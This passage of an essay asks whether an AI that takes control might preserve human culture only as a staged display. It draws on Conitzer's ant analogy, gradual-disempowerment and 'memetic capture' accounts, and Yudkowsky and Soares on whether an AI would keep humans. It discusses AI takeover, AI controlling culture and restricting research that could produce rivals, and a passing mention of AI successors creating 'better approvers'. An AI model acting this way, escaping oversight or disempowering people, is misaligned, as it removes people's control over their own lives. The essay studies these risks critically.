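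Reshaping doesn't require bad intentions either. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines humans whose purpose is to serve ants, to think about superintelligent AI that serves people. In one of his stories, humans have spread across the galaxy to protect the ants from disease, meteorites and the ageing of the sun. The ants remain on Earth because the Ant Hill is a "sacred concept" that the humans may not modify. Conitzer wonders whether the ants might have liked to live on other planets, even in slightly different hills.

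How bad this is depends on whom the rule binds, which is unclear in his story. If the rule only requires humans to leave the hills alone, it protects the ants' freedom, though they miss some help they might have wanted. If humans also stop the ants from building a new kind of hill, they are treating the ants roughly as South Korea treated pansori singers.

The members of the Kashgar mäshräp group could not correct their custodian, and they went to prison merely for meeting. But human custodians often lose control. Franco's government fell, and American museums now need consent from tribes before they exhibit sacred objects. History therefore supports the last premise only for limited periods. Showing that people could never correct an AI would require arguments about AI as well as historical examples.

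### A wedding with ten features

To test the premise about separation, suppose an AI learns about weddings from videos and lists ten visible features: a white dress, rings, flowers, a procession, an officiant, witnesses, vows, a kiss, a meal and a dance. It gives each wedding one point per feature and provides better housing to towns with higher average scores.

Actors who stage a wedding with all ten features score 10, and a couple in jeans who say their vows to an officiant in front of two witnesses score 3, but only the couple are married afterwards.

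A town might hold fifty plain weddings a year and fifty with all ten features, for an average score of 6.5. If it replaces the plain weddings with fifty pageants, the average rises to 10 while the number of marriages falls from a hundred to fifty. The AI could conclude from the score that marriage was healthier than ever.

Conitzer describes a similar case in which humans get deep satisfaction from spearing anteaters near an ant colony, so they farm anteaters and release them beside the ants. The humans defend the colony more often than ever, but some of the ants get eaten.

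To tell a wedding from a pageant, the AI needs to require that the ceremony marries two people who were not married before, and that the marriage has consequences after the guests go home. A pageant would fail this test immediately. Requiring more visible features, such as crying, would not help, because actors can perform those too.

Even this could go wrong if the AI controlled the marriage register. It could pair people off, hold the ceremony and enforce the results. The marriages would be real, but nobody would have chosen them, so the AI would also have to let people refuse to marry and leave a marriage later.

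Over time, that freedom would lead to cancelled weddings, divorces and ceremonies that the AI found ugly. But if the AI just added "some cancellations" to its list, it could stage those too. The couple must actually be able to refuse, whether or not anyone ever sees them do it.

### Routes without a takeover

People could also lose authority over their culture without any single AI taking control. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people have influenced economies, states and cultures largely because these needed human participation. If AI replaces the participants, people could lose that influence through many separate decisions that each looked reasonable.

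One account describes culture as a population of ideas and practices that compete to spread. Until now, they have all needed people to carry them on. A recipe spread if it fed people, and a practice that badly harmed a community tended to disappear when that community lost out to others. This protection was always weak, and many harmful practices lasted for centuries. But AI systems can increasingly write songs, choose who hears them and discuss them afterwards. Practices could then spread because they suited AI systems, regardless of their effect on people.

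Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome and an extreme one. In the milder one, human culture flourishes but becomes marginal. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America today, who produce elaborate art and share knowledge more widely than before but have little influence on the states around them. In the extreme one, culture develops mainly among AI systems, and people can no longer understand it or benefit from it.

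Neither result is quite a human display. A tribe that runs its own ceremonies has kept a living practice, even if the government hardly listens to it, and culture made by machines for machines doesn't need human performers. A smaller point in the same discussion is closest to folklorization, which is that human artists may increasingly work for AI audiences, as some already work for recommendation algorithms. Outsiders would then judge their work, as juries did with Turino's Andean musicians.

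Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, develops the cultural part of this account. He defines memetic capture as a process in which AI agents gradually take over how communities produce, select, pass on and contest their culture. The culture then no longer mainly serves people or responds to what they want, and they can no longer recognize that this has happened. He describes three mechanisms:

- In production displacement, AI systems make stories, images and music more cheaply than people can, so human creators lose income and audiences.
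- In selection displacement, AI systems decide which works and ideas reach people.
- In participation displacement, people talk to AI companions, tutors and therapists instead of working out their values with one another.

Selection displacement most resembles folklorization, because people can keep making and enjoying culture while something else determines what spreads. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how the same pattern could appear in politics: elections would continue, but the important decisions would have moved into systems that voters cannot understand.

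Kulveit et al. and Sahoo both use the example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and later models from other companies could take on the same character with a little prompting. This shows that a pattern of behaviour can pass from one AI system to another. But it is weak evidence that people are losing control of their culture, because the character spread mostly through people and companies now modify their models to suppress it.

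A more serious problem with Sahoo's definition is that if being captured includes not noticing, a contented community could be either healthy or captured, and its members' opinions can't show which. Sahoo argues that people don't notice cultural loss because culture shapes the preferences by which they would judge it. This may be true, particularly for children who have only ever known the display, but in most of the precedents people did notice. The Zuni knew that their gods were missing, and several Vimbuza healers objected to the festival. It would help to ask whether a community's members could change or end a practice, which doesn't depend on how they feel about it.

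Sahoo also proposes an index of human influence on culture, which is a weighted average of four measures:

$$C = w_p\pi_p + w_s\pi_s + w_r\pi_r + w_d\pi_d$$

The measures are the share of widely consumed works that people made ($\pi_p$), the share of selection decisions that people made ($\pi_s$), how much people interact with one another rather than with AI ($\pi_r$), and the diversity of what AI systems produce and promote ($\pi_d$). The weights add up to 1.

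Suppose an AI has people sing and dance for one another all day, in many styles, but chooses the whole programme. If the four measures each run from 0 to 1 and are weighted equally, this society could score 1, 0, 1 and 1, for an average of 0.75. A freer city with AI-made pop songs and many chatbots might score 0.6 on all four, which gives it a lower average.

Sahoo supplements the average with a rule that a sharp fall in any one measure would trigger a review, so regulators would notice if the share of selection decisions made by humans dropped towards zero. He also wants citizens' assemblies, chosen by lot, to have binding powers over cultural uses of AI. The assemblies are more relevant to folklorization than the index, because they would give people authority rather than measure how much they seem to have.

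Gradual loss isn't inevitable either. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that accounts of this kind assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled while AI systems still needed people for much of the work, culture would still depend on human hosts, and people would keep some of their leverage.

### How an AI would differ from human custodians

The minorities in the earlier cases usually had some refuge or outside help. An Amish family could close the dining room to tourists, Uyghurs in Kazakhstan could hold gatherings that were dangerous in Xinjiang, and the Miami found allies at a university and dictionaries in archives. An AI with worldwide control might leave people no private rooms, no country outside its control and no independent allies, and it could edit the archives. People would then struggle to revive their practices, even if they still wanted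 them back.

Kulveit and colleagues add that even the worst human systems still relied on people, which gave those people some influence. But those systems did not need every group of people. The United States, for example, wanted the Crow's land more than their work. Some minorities have therefore already been in roughly the position that Kulveit and colleagues fear for everyone, though they could still persuade other humans to help them, which humanity as a whole could not do.

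Human custodians also had human motives. Franco's Ministry wanted tourists, so it had reason to keep a parade that people would enjoy watching. An AI's taste might be much stranger, and the forms it preserved might not look right even to a casual observer. Training on human work could pull it towards familiar forms, as present image models tend to produce lanterns and red roofs, but Soares thinks drives learned in training might lead to the puppet shows he describes.

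An AI might be less restrictive than a state in one respect. States have tended to preserve a minority's costumes but restrict its courts, because the courts could challenge the state. A village court could not threaten a sufficiently powerful AI, so the AI might leave it alone. The AI would have more reason to restrict activities that could threaten it, such as research that might produce a rival AI. People might then keep their songs, religions and laws but lose part of their science.

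To preserve more than the display of a culture, an AI would have to understand what people use their practices for and also care about it. A ministry can ruin a ritual because nobody in the office knows what it is for, and a capable AI presumably wouldn't make that mistake. But the Christians and doctors who welcomed Vimbuza as a dance knew that it was a treatment, and they wanted only the dance for that reason.

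### Whether an AI would keep anyone

Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI with goals of its own would most likely preserve nothing. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, they argue that happy, free people are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem. They think people who expect AI to keep us start with the outcome they want and then invent reasons for it.

This diagnosis applies more to hopes that an AI would protect human freedom than to the idea that it would keep humans on display, which few people would like. But the argument about efficiency applies to both. An AI that wanted wedding dances could probably create better dancers than humans, just as Agent-4's successors created better approvers.

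Yudkowsky and Soares do allow for exceptions. *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* considers an AI that values humans as historical relics. Such an AI might preserve our brains in something like amber, or keep a digital record of how our atoms were arranged. It might sell copies of the record to aliens, who could run the copied people in a kind of zoo. They don't regard any of these outcomes as a happy ending.

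*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about survival. Sparing humanity would take very little of a superintelligence's resources, so it would need to care about us only slightly to do so. Training on human writing might produce that much care. The post compares this to how people would probably treat a civilization of intelligent octopuses if leaving it alone were safe and took few resources. It also argues that farm animals suffer because we want something from them, whereas a superintelligence would have no use for us.

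For the same reason, an AI is less likely to preserve human culture as a display. The Ministry interfered with the Alarde because it wanted something from the parade. An AI that wanted nothing from human culture would have no reason to stage it, and one that cared about people in the right way would let them run their own culture. An AI would keep human culture as a display only if it cared about the forms of human life but too little about the people living it. Such an AI is possible, since human beings have often cared about other cultures in this way, but it is a special case.

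Some commenters on the post doubted that even a surviving humanity would like the result. One recalled that Jeff Bezos had recovered Apollo 11 rocket engines from the ocean floor and given them to the Smithsonian. The engines survived as exhibits, and the commenter argued that we might not get to choose what we survive as. One reply describes how a stingy AI could let everyone die and later restart humanity from genetic data and internet archives, with AIs pretending to be the first human society. The children might eventually turn that imitation into a living culture if the AI let them change it, but everyone alive now would still be dead.

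These arguments rely on analogies with octopuses, pandas and rocket engines, each of which favours a different conclusion. Yudkowsky and Soares call the comparison with nature conservation "a kind of wishful thinking". Conitzer says his own analogy with ants is "very much broken" in one respect, because humans and ants both evolved, while people make AI. Comparisons with colonized peoples have a similar weakness, because colonizers and colonized were all human and could learn each other's languages, intermarry and change sides.

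The precedents are also a biased sample. Folklorists write about a festival that a ministry has spoiled, or about one that surprisingly recovered. They seldom write about a village whose dances no official ever noticed. We therefore can't use the share of published cases that ended badly to estimate how often even human custodians turn practices into displays.

The chance that human culture is preserved as a display can be written as *a* × *b* × *c*, where *a* is the chance that people permanently lose control to AI, suddenly or gradually, *b* is the chance that they then survive, and *c* is the chance that their practices then become a display. The precedents bear only on *c*, and they show how this could happen but not how likely it is. Even a precise value for *c* would leave most of the disagreement unresolved. Two people who agree on *a* and *c* but put *b* at 0.01 and 0.8 will have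 estimates that differ by a factor of eighty.
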